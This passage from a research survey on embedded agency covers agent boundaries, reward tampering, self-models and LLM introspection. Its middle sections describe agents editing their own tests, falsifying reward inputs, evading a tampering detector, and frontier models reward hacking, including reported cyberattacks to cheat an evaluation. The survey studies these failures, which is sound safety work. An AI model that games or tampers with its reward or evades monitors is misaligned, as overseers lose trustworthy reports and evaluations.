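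Including training can also produce odd groupings. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* describes a hypothetical case in which Claude and GPT take turns writing replies and a training algorithm rewards them as a single player. They have different weights but share a context and a reward. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm merges agents that share a goal, so it might well count the two as one agent.

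Measurement would settle many of the disputed entries in the table, such as whether the agent adapts during a job or how much its colleagues' edits bypass its senses. It would not settle the dispute over training, because the accounts address different questions about it. Other disagreements are harder to classify. For example, Rupert could accept every measurement of how the agent uses its notes and still deny that they are part of its mind. Someone who thinks the boundary is a choice of description would reply that Rupert and Clark then have nothing left to disagree about.

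Courts may need a single answer anyway. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection, consults other companies' models, and ends up using a defense contractor's network without permission. They distinguish two legal tasks: "thin" identification, which connects each AI action to a responsible human, and "thick" identification, which picks out AI agents with stable, coherent goals so that penalties fall on something that will respond to them. Thick identification is close to the causal test, since a penalty deters only a system that adapts to consequences.

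Arbel and colleagues propose creating a boundary instead of looking for an existing one. An "A-corp" would be a legal entity that people own and AIs run. It would hold money and computing power, and it could act only through a secure digital certificate. The AIs controlling an A-corp would have a strong reason to share its certificate only with AIs that had the same goals, and Arbel and colleagues expect competition to eliminate A-corps that share it carelessly. A badly run A-corp could still do a lot of damage before it failed. But the rule for the coding agent would be clear, because whether an instance acted for the A-corp would depend on whether it was using the certificate, not on which weights it ran on.

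## Reward tampering: is the reward process inside or outside?

Reward tampering means raising the reward an agent receives by changing the process that produces it, instead of doing the task. The coding agent tampers with its reward if it edits its tests so that any code will pass. Many authors call this *wireheading*, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a button to stimulate the pleasure centers of their brains, and forgot to eat and sleep.

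The standard agent–environment loop cannot describe tampering, because whatever reward arrives is correct by definition. Suppose the coding agent can either fix a bug in an hour or edit the tests in a minute, and gets a reward of 1 either way. In this loop, an agent that prefers earlier rewards should edit the tests. To call this tampering, we need to know what reward the designers meant to give and which part of the world was supposed to calculate it.

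The standard reinforcement learning loop assumes that the agent cannot tamper with its reward. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this the secure feedback assumption. They also point out that the loop uses reward both to measure how well the agent is doing and to train it. Once the agent can alter its reward, a designer needs a separate measure of success.

### Two reward functions in one diagram

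Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore distinguish the reward an agent observes, $R_t$, from the reward its designers intend, $R^*_t$:

$$R_t = R(S_t;\, \Theta^{R}_t) \qquad\qquad R^{*}_t = R(S_t;\, \Theta^{R}_*)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state of the world, $\Theta^R_t$ is the reward function running at time $t$, and $\Theta^R_*$ is the one the designers want. The running function can change from step to step, because the user updates it or the agent interferes with it, so it works much like a mechanism variable.

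They then draw a *causal influence diagram*, a causal graph with squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. On the diagram, this requires a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions, through the event, to a reward. Without such a path, designers can rule out the goal however capable the agent becomes, but a path shows only that the goal is possible. For a standard agent, one path runs from its action to the next reward function and on to later rewards.

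The running example is a robot that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. One setting determines the reward for each diamond and another the reward for each rock, and each setting flips between −1 and +1 when the robot stands on a certain tile. At the start, the settings wrongly reward rocks instead of diamonds, but the user corrects them if the robot passes by. The best policy for a standard agent is to set both to +1 and collect everything. If it then brings in one diamond and two rocks, its observed reward is 1 + 2 = 3, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1.

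In a second version, the robot tampers with the reward function's inputs rather than the function itself. The function counts the diamonds that the robot's camera shows in the goal area, and the robot can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. The coding agent would be tampering with the reward function if it rewrote the tests to make them easier to pass, and with the inputs if it gave the unchanged tests a false record of what the program did.

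An agent whose code passes because the tests have a gap has *gamed* a badly specified reward, without either kind of tampering. The post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* points out that this can happen whether or not an agent is embedded, but it treats changes to the reward function, or to the signal it sends, as problems of embeddedness.

### Remedies and their assumptions

One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to have the agent judge every future by its current reward function. At step $k$ it maximizes the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta^R_k)$ over future steps, instead of $R(S_t; \Theta^R_t)$. Flipping the settings then adds nothing to a plan's score, because the agent scores the resulting pile of rocks and diamonds with the old settings.

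Such an agent may still want to protect its present reward function, because a future self with different rewards would pursue something else. In the example, an agent that takes this into account avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as though its present reward function would guide all its later actions. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

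Both designs assume that rewards depend only on the state of the world and that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The self-protecting design also assumes that the reward function carries no information about how the world will change. Privacy looks doubtful for the coding agent, because the tests that determine its reward may also determine whether the company releases the code. An agent rewarded for released code would then have a reason to edit the tests, even if it judged the results by its current reward function.

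Another approach is to make the agent learn the intended reward function in a way its actions can't bias. It can treat the function as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence. The designers then have to specify how the evidence relates to what the user wants, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn the relationship from data. If they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction. Alternatively, the agent can pursue the reward function the user would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. The designers then don't have to specify that relationship, but this approach requires accurate predictions of what would have happened under the policy. Either kind of agent may still want to learn about its reward function faster. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues mention that the agent might forcefully interrogate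 the user.

One solution to tampering with the reward function's inputs is a reward function that takes the agent's whole history as input and gives reward only if the agent has followed a policy known to do the task. Such a function exists whenever some deterministic policy does the task reliably, but a designer who knew that policy could program it directly. A more practical solution bases the reward on what the agent believes about the world. A robot that knows it taped pictures of diamonds to its lens need not believe that there are more diamonds. For this to work, the agent must use its current way of forming beliefs to judge the future, and the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had already shown that some belief-based rewards directly favor self-delusion.

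All these results assume well-defined channels for actions and observations. So the remedies treat the reward process as something the agent can affect, but otherwise keep the dualistic boundary between agent and environment.

### Which parts the agent can reach

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) starts from AIXI, which can influence only the state of the outside world, and then lets the agent's actions change a few of its own parts at a time. This gives the agent six things it can tamper with: the reward signal, the function that computes the reward, the observation, the function that produces the observation, its belief, and the rule that updates the belief.

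Which of these helps the agent depends on what the reward is based on. If the reward comes directly from the state of the world, falsifying observations gains the agent nothing. If it comes from observations, the agent has a reason to falsify them, and if it comes from beliefs, the agent may have a reason to edit those. Everitt and colleagues can still use beliefs as a remedy because their agent evaluates an edit with its present beliefs, under which the edit achieves nothing.

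Majha and colleagues tested the first four routes on an approximation of AIXI in small grid worlds, where the agent tampered by stepping on a blue tile. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the tile. This is not surprising for the reward signal, where tampering raised the payoff to about $10^{16}$.

They define an agent as vulnerable to wireheading if access to its own parts changes what it does. They acknowledge that this includes some good behavior, such as an agent repairing a fault in its own sensors. They also found it difficult to separate the state of the world from the observation, and settled on a loose rule that observations are whatever directly affects the sensors.

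### Rewards made of movable blocks

In those grid worlds, the designers had to add a special tile for tampering. Kumar and colleagues wanted tampering to arise from ordinary physics. Their platform, REALab, is a simulated 3D world with no separate reward channel. It stores the reward as the distance between two blocks on the floor, which the agent can pick up or push. Moving one block distorts the reward for a single step, while moving the other distorts all later rewards.

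The mathematical version is a *corrupt-feedback* decision process. At each step the agent may send a query, $K_t$, such as "how good would this action be?". The supervisor's true answer is $D_{t+1}$, but the agent receives

$$\tilde{D}_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$$

where the function $c$ describes how the state of the world distorts the answer. The designers judge the agent by a true reward that it never sees.

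In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used REALab to compare several kinds of agent. The task was to collect small apples worth 1 each and then unlock a door to a large apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reward the agent read ever differed from the true reward by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
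|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard, reading the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, reading the blocks, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |

The approval agents learn from a supervisor's rating of each action. The rating reflects the action's long-term consequences, so these agents only maximize the next rating and have no reason to seek out blocks. They still tampered when they came across a block on the way to the apples.

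*Decoupled* approval removes that incentive as well. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, performs one and asks for a rating of the other. Suppose that carrying a block adds 100 to every rating. An ordinary agent gets the extra 100 for the act of carrying, so it learns to carry blocks. The decoupled agent gets the extra 100 whichever action it asked about, so on average the bonus favors no action over any other. Formally, if $a$ is the action performed, $k$ the action rated, $\delta$ the true rating and $c_{s'}$ the distortion in the state that follows $a$, the average update is

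$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\, \nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\, \nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big]$$

The distortion disappears because $k$ is independent of $a$, and $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$, the direction that makes $k$ more likely, averages to zero.

This proof assumes that the distortion adds the same amount to every rating, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. It fails if an action raises its own ratings, as when an assistant persuades its user that persuasion is helpful. Their ratings also came from a network trained earlier with secure rewards, but a real project would need people to supply them.

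The detector's failure may be the more useful warning. When Uesato and colleagues tested the detector on a standard agent that had not trained against it, it caught every episode with tampering. But an agent that did train against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

In REALab, an agent still can't alter its own source code or internal calculations. Kumar and colleagues also say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to keep its feedback working. Even with a secure reward, the standard agent disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes.

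### Models that grade themselves

Language models increasingly evaluate their own work during training, so the source of the reward is inside the agent on almost any account of the agent's boundary. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that tampering is then the best policy if rewards run from 0 to 1, some tampering action is always available and always yields 1, and honest actions yield an average of at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$.

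If $\gamma$ is the weight the agent gives to each step relative to the one before, an agent that always tampers collects $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. One that acts honestly now and does as well as possible afterwards collects at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}}$$

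An agent whose best honest reward is 0.2 gains at least 0.8 by tampering, and one whose best is 0.99 gains at least 0.01. The guaranteed gain shrinks as the agent gets better at the task, but reaches zero only for a perfect agent. If tampering carried a reliable penalty, the first condition would no longer hold.

Africa and Ting then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. In the first condition, the model graded its own answer and received the grade as its reward. In the second, it graded its answer but the reward came from outside. In the third, it gave no grade and the reward again came from outside.

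On summarization, Llama's self-graded reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was near 0.05. Under outside grading, its accuracy was about 0.20. Inflation, the average self-grade minus accuracy, was about 0.92 when the grades determined the reward and about 0.55 when they did not. On the two tasks with clear right answers, inflation was near zero or negative when the grades didn't affect the reward. A model can learn to inflate its grades and still answer most questions correctly, as Mistral did on arithmetic, where its accuracy was 0.75.

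The 0.55 figure probably overstates the models' overconfidence, because the accuracy score for summaries measures how much of their wording matches a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words. The comparison between conditions is more reliable, since the models had the same instructions and only the source of the reward differed. Africa and Ting caution that they tested two small models and a very simple form of tampering. They add that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when the grades don't affect its reward, for instance to influence whether its developers release it.

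Access to the reward process can hurt an agent's performance even if the agent rarely uses it. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) trained agents on a grid puzzle with a locked door, using a reward formula that an automated search had found. All 20 training runs solved the puzzle. When the agents also had a free action that gave them access to their own reward process, only 4 of 20 runs solved it. Late in training, these agents used that action on 7.9% of steps, less often than if they had chosen actions at random.

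### Evidence from frontier models

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) surveys two years of evidence about *reward hacking*, the broader behavior of scoring well by unintended means. In one set of 2025 tests by the evaluator METR, the rate of reward hacking was 80%. It rose to 95% when the prompt said to use only methods the task's designer likely intended, and fell to 70% when the prompt said not to reward hack. In early 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to reward hack about 80% of the time on an early version of one software benchmark. Studies disagree on whether more capable models reward hack more often.

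Much of this is not tampering in the strict sense. An auditor model judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up a known answer in 63% of its successes on a software benchmark, but looking up an answer doesn't change the tests. Rogero also reports that some agents attack the tests themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI models went outside whatever boundary the evaluators had in mind and carried out cyberattacks on the company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on an evaluation.

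In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic researchers trained a large model on 80 real training environments known to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model was willing to tamper with its own reward function and attacked outside systems to get answers. Before this training, the model never attacked anything without authorization. The trained model appeared aligned where no grader was evident, so ordinary behavioral tests would have missed the problem.

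Other evidence suggests that models come to treat the grader as something separate from the task. By Rogero's account, the researchers behind *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave OpenAI's o3 conflicting information about what its users, developers and grader wanted, and o3 increasingly sided with the grader as training progressed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, says that even training on harmless-looking shortcuts can teach a model to represent its evaluator this way.

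Some apparent tampering is innocent. In *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), models sometimes edited the code for their own reward. A commenter read the samples the study had counted as tampering and found that in most of them, the model had noticed a function that always returned −10 and reasonably concluded that it was broken. Good behavior can also be accidental. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), models scored well on a test of whether they would let people interrupt them, but only because they had misunderstood the environment.

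Developers report progress. On coding problems with no honest solution, Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of the time, and 20% when told not to, according to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of its system card. Both rates were lower than those of any earlier Claude model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that in an evaluation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

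### What each account counts as tampering

Suppose the coding agent edits its tests so that they pass. If a Markov blanket leaves the tests outside the agent, the edit goes out through the terminal and the higher reward comes back as an input. Nothing has leaked across the blanket, so the edit looks like any other action. If the blanket encloses the tests, the edit changes the agent's interior without passing through its inputs, which counts as infiltration. But a developer who corrects a faulty test also causes infiltration, so a measure of infiltration can't distinguish tampering from maintenance.

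The causal account does better because an experimenter can test why the agent edits the tests. She could base the reward on a copy of the tests that the agent can't reach, give the agent time to learn this, and see whether it still edits the original. If it stops, it was probably editing for the reward. If it continues, it may have thought the tests were broken, like the models that found the function stuck at −10. She would still have to ask the designers whether the agent was allowed to fix broken tests.

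An extended-mind theorist would look at how the agent uses the tests. If it runs them constantly and trusts the results, they are arguably part of how it judges its own work, and editing them is closer to self-deception than to forgery. But an agent that knows it forged the results has no reason to trust them, so the tests would then fail Clark and Chalmers's third condition, which requires that trust. Hidden tests that the agent never consults don't qualify as part of its mind.

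On the bridge-rule account, the problem is to determine what the reward is evidence of. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* analyzes an idealized agent that gets a large reward when its designers are satisfied with something in the world. The agent may conclude that they were satisfied with the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) gives an example in which the agent considers the hypothesis that its reward is the number someone types on a certain keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from taking over the keyboard to test this hypothesis. The hypothesis may be true, so an agent that tampers need not be mistaken about anything. A sufficiently pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst of its plausible hypotheses, would expect little from taking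 over the keyboard and would leave it alone.

Everitt and colleagues give some support to the view that the boundary is a choice of description. They say that nobody can identify tampering with a reward function in a standard decision process, because it depends on which part of the environment one interprets as the reward function and on the conditions the designers had in mind. But once the designers have stated those conditions, whether the agent broke them no longer depends on how one describes the system.

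### Redrawing the boundary and rebuilding it

Moving the reward calculation across the agent's boundary on a diagram only changes what we call the behavior. We say the agent tampered with the world if the tests are outside the boundary, and with itself if they are inside. The incentive is the same because, as Jiang showed, the average reward a given policy earns doesn't depend on where the boundary is.

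An engineer can change the incentive by changing what the agent can affect. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) proposes checking every requirement of a training task against evidence the agent cannot write. A verifier with no network connection scores each requirement separately, and the reward is 1 only if every score is 1. This would also catch an agent that reports running a check it never ran. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating the reward process can keep up with increasingly capable agents, and the attack on Hugging Face gives some support to that doubt. Decoupled approval instead leaves the blocks within the agent's reach but removes the benefit of moving them, provided the distortion affects all ratings equally.

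Either change may come too late for a model that has already learned to seek reward. Anthropic's experimental model tried to satisfy graders in simulated tests, even though it could earn no further training reward there. Securing the tests at that stage would limit what such a model could do but not change what it had learned to pursue.

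## Self-models: can an agent represent itself as part of the world?

A coding agent needs a *self-model* to predict whether it would edit its own tests. A self-model is an agent's representation of itself, its policy or the hardware that runs it. An accurate one is hard to build because an embedded agent has no room for a complete copy of itself, and because its predictions about what it will do can interfere with deciding what to do.

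### No room for a complete copy

Suppose an agent with $n$ bits of memory keeps an exact record of every bit. The record fills the memory, so the agent can't store anything else, such as a model of the world. Compression rarely helps much, because fewer than one in a thousand of the memory's possible states have a description that saves more than ten bits. Storing only the agent's program takes less space, and a program can contain its own source code. But if the agent ran that code to predict its next action, the copy would start by running another copy, and so on, so the agent would never get a prediction.

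*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes an embedded agent as an automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states, running inside a larger computation. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends on its own color and those of its eight neighbors. A region's boundary consists of the surrounding cells that can affect it, and it widens the further ahead one looks. For a single cell, the boundary contains 8 cells when looking one step ahead and 24 when looking two steps ahead.

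They prove that if the boundary at some such distance coincides with the automaton's inputs, the automaton is equivalent to a standard agent facing a partly hidden environment. But with finitely many internal states, it can't produce some sequences of inputs and outputs. This is a limit on behavior and not strictly a theorem about self-copies. They come closer to one when they observe that the automaton can only estimate the complexity of its own behavior, because calculating it exactly would take more computing power than the automaton has.

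In another experiment, agents observed nothing except their own actions and had to keep acting in ways that they could predict only by continuing to learn. Agents whose policy was an ordinary nonlinear deep network soon failed at this, while those with a deep linear network continued to succeed and did better with more layers.

### When an action becomes evidence

An agent that is certain it will do *A* can't use conditional probability to work out what would follow from *B*, as Emmy found. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* deals with this by requiring a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent must give every action a nonzero probability after every history. Adding one completely random universe to its hypotheses is enough. But if every other hypothesis gives *A* a probability of 1, conditioning on *B* rules out all of them and leaves only the random universe. The agent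 can then calculate what would follow from *B*, but the result is useless because it predicts random observations. The agent needs hypotheses in which it might do *B* for some better reason than chance.

Even then, an agent that predicts its own actions may treat them as evidence. Suppose the coding agent has two hypotheses that it considers equally likely. In one, the code is faulty and the agent runs the tests with probability 0.9. In the other, the code is fine and the agent runs them with probability 0.1. If it runs the tests, the probability that the code is faulty becomes

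$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* picks whichever action would be the best news. If choosing to run tests is evidence that the code has faults, this agent has a reason not to run them, even though running tests doesn't cause faults. A defender of the theory could reply that an agent that already knows why it is inclined to run the tests learns nothing more about the code from choosing to run them, but that requires a good self-model.

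### Joint AIXI and the echo

AIXI avoids these problems by leaving itself out of its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way of putting it back in. Their *joint AIXI* uses one distribution, $\xi_U$, to predict the whole sequence $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \ldots$, where $a_t$ is an action and $e_t$ is a *percept*, an observation together with a reward. The distribution is a mixture of hypotheses, with more weight on the simpler ones. After a history $h$ and an action $a_t$, joint AIXI predicts the next percept by

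$$\xi^U(e_t \mid h, a_t) = \sum_i \frac{w_i\, \nu_i(h a_t)}{\xi_U(h a_t)}\; \nu_i(e_t \mid h a_t)$$

Here $\nu_i$ is a hypothesis, $w_i$ is its starting weight, and the fraction is its current weight. In AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight only by predicting percepts well. In joint AIXI, it also gains weight by predicting the agent's own actions, so joint AIXI reasons like the agent that avoided running its tests. Researchers had usually assumed this design would fail, but nobody had analyzed it in detail.

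Wyeth and Hutter test it on about the simplest environment there is, one that echoes the agent. The agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward:

$$\mu(e_t \mid h, a_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e_t = a_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the actions are 1, 0, 1, 1, the full sequence is 11 00 11 11, and a person would quickly see that each reward equals the action before it. Yet for some infinite sequence of actions, the combined probability that joint AIXI's predictor assigns to the true rewards goes to zero.

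The probability of the whole reward sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step, so it can go to zero even if the individual probabilities stay well above zero. This happens if the probability the predictor gives to the right reward keeps falling, however rarely, below some fixed number less than 1. If that probability is 0.9 on a hundred occasions and 1 on all the others, the product is below 0.00003. AIXI's own predictor has the echo environment among its hypotheses, so the probability it gives to the true reward sequence never falls below some fixed positive number, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a variant of joint AIXI that reweights its hypotheses only by how well they predict percepts. Up to a constant factor, this variant gives the true percepts at least as much probability as AIXI does.

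The positive result depends on a technical step, *normalizing* the predictor $\xi_U$. A program may stop, or run forever without printing anything more, so the probabilities that $\xi_U$ gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. The remainder is the probability that the sequence ends. Normalizing divides each symbol's probability by the sum, so that they add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that in any deterministic environment on AIXI's list, as long as the percepts keep coming, the normalized predictor's probability for the true percept goes to 1, whatever actions the agent takes.

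That includes the echo environment with the same actions that made the original predictor fail. In the long run, the original predictor's mistake is to give too much probability to the sequence ending, rather than to the wrong reward. At a bad step, it might give 0.6 to the right reward, 0.001 to the wrong one and 0.399 to the sequence ending. Normalizing turns the 0.6 into 0.998. Nobody knows whether a similar result holds when the environment involves chance, but Wyeth and Hutter think it is unlikely.

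Neither theorem establishes how joint AIXI would behave when it picks its own actions. The failure requires a sequence of actions that no program can compute, and joint AIXI might never produce one. Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them describes its choices correctly, and Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume worst-case actions. The positive result covers only the path the agent takes. An agent could predict perfectly what follows the actions it takes and still be wrong about the actions it avoids, so it might never discover a better one.

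### Agents on their own lists

A Bayesian predictor will learn to predict correctly if the truth is among its hypotheses, a condition called the *grain of truth*. This condition is hard to satisfy when agents model each other. If agent 1 adds agent 2's policy to its hypotheses, agent 1's beliefs change, and so does its best policy. Agent 2 must then add that new policy to its own hypotheses, which changes agent 2's best policy, and so on. To satisfy the condition, each agent's hypotheses must already include the policy that is best for the other agent given the other agent's hypotheses.

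*Reflective oracles* make such lists possible. An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult for answers they couldn't compute. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle, such as whether a given program outputs 1 with probability above one half. A program could query the oracle about itself and then do the opposite of what the oracle answers, which would make any fixed answer wrong. The oracle avoids this by answering at random when the probability is exactly one half. The program then outputs 1 half the time, so neither answer contradicts its behavior.

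Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist, and used them to build a version of AIXI that can consider environments containing other agents of its own kind. Later work found a reflective oracle that a program can approximate ever more closely. Wyeth and Hutter call this version of AIXI an excellent and perhaps neglected approach, but it still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself. As in the original AIXI, the agent is also outside the environment it plans for, although that environment may contain copies of it.

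*Self-AIXI*, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and keeps a separate list of hypotheses about each. At every step it chooses the action that looks best if it then behaves as it predicts. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI if, among other conditions, its real policy is on its list, but they didn't show that any suitable list contains that policy. Two papers in 2025 used reflective oracles to show that one does. Self-AIXI has a self-model, but it treats agent and environment as independent, so it learns nothing about the world by learning about its own policy.

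Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had gone much further in 2012 with *space-time embedded intelligence*. In their most extreme model, the agent is just some of the bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter think this model captures every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* keeps joint AIXI's single distribution and supplies the missing grain of truth. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The paper proves that there is a universal predictor whose hypotheses include universes with agents that use the same predictor, so these agents can form consistent predictions of each other. It also proves that if simpler universes get more weight, the agent's policy and its environment always carry some information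 about each other. This is because a universe containing two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one containing two different agents.

This matters when an agent meets its copy. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If an agent thinks its opponent will make the same choice with probability $p$, it expects $3p$ from cooperating and $p + 5(1-p)$ from defecting. Cooperating is better when

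$$3p > 5 - 4p, \qquad \text{that is, } p > 5/7$$

An exact copy has $p = 1$, so the agent cooperates, whereas under classical game theory both copies defect. The same evidential reasoning gave the coding agent a reason to skip its tests. This reasoning is a strength only if the link between the agent's choice and the world is real.

Even here, part of the boundary remains. Every universe still produces alternating actions and percepts, so the agent has fixed channels. When the ideal agent plans, it also replaces its self-model with the policy it is trying to improve. For example, it may predict that somebody will reprogram it on Friday, but it plans as though it will still choose Friday's actions itself.

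### Language models predicting their own behavior

According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, agents built on language models resemble the paper's ideal agents because one model predicts both the agent's actions and its observations. But a model could be good at predicting AI systems in general without containing any information specific to itself.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tried to separate the two by comparing what 12 models predicted about themselves with what the models did in nine sets of tests. In one set, a model answers exam questions, a user disputes its correct answers, and the researchers record how often it gives in on each subject. They scored predictions by their correlation with actual behavior, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

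| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Average measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

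The models had some idea of how AI assistants behave, but asking them about themselves added nothing useful and made their answers more flattering. They put the rate of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower when the question was about "you" than when it was about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar found no detectable improvement in larger models, though they can't rule out a small one.

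They also trained four models on records of the models' own behavior. The models learned to predict the recorded behavior, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their answers partly described their behavior before training. This is a small version of the loop in which each agent's list has to track policies that the list itself changes.

Other researchers look for *privileged access*, information about a model that the model has and an outside observer lacks. In an experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues, models trained to predict their own behavior did better than other models trained to predict that same behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran a similar comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and found no advantage. But in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behavior more than other models'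 explanations did, even when the other models were stronger.

These results may be compatible. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's response to one prompt is represented in the calculation that produces it, so the model could learn to report it. A rate across hundreds of situations isn't represented in any single calculation.

### Detecting changes to internal states

A model can also have information about its present state without being able to predict its behavior. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by recording the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as bread, and adding it to the model's calculations during an unrelated conversation. He told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept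 about 20% of the time. It had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own reply. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's released models that he tested reported one.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported up to 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B up to 31.7%, depending on where in the network they added the pattern. Neither named the right concept more than about 14% of the time, and 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". At many settings, the models were just as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported real injections more often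 than that. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found a matching division inside Gemma3-27B. Some internal features respond to the disturbance and switch off others that normally produce the answer "no", while largely separate parts of the network name the concept. Before its final stages of training, the model couldn't tell injections from controls and reported an injection in 42.3% of the controls. In another open model, the ability appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Removing Gemma's tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of controls. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), adding a document about introspection to the prompt cut Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%,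 but the same approach helped Qwen-32B.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials to Lindsey's test in which they left the model's internal calculations alone and instead told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. An injection is infiltration in Critch's sense, whereas an instruction comes in through the input channel like any other text, so a model that could locate its own boundary should be able to tell them apart. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's result in the original test, but often reported these instructions as injections. When they also had the option of answering that someone had manipulated the text, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

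Singh and colleagues don't conclude that these models lack introspection, and they expect training could teach models to make the distinction. They also examined experiments where models predict labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input words predicted the labels as well as the models did, so those experiments don't show that the models introspected.

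### Recognizing their own words

A model's outputs leave its boundary and may come back later as text in a notes file. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked 10 models which of the 10 had written a given passage. The models were right 10–11% of the time, while random guessing would be right 10% of the time. For longer passages, 97.7% of their answers named GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that GPT-5 couldn't be the author because OpenAI hadn't released it yet.

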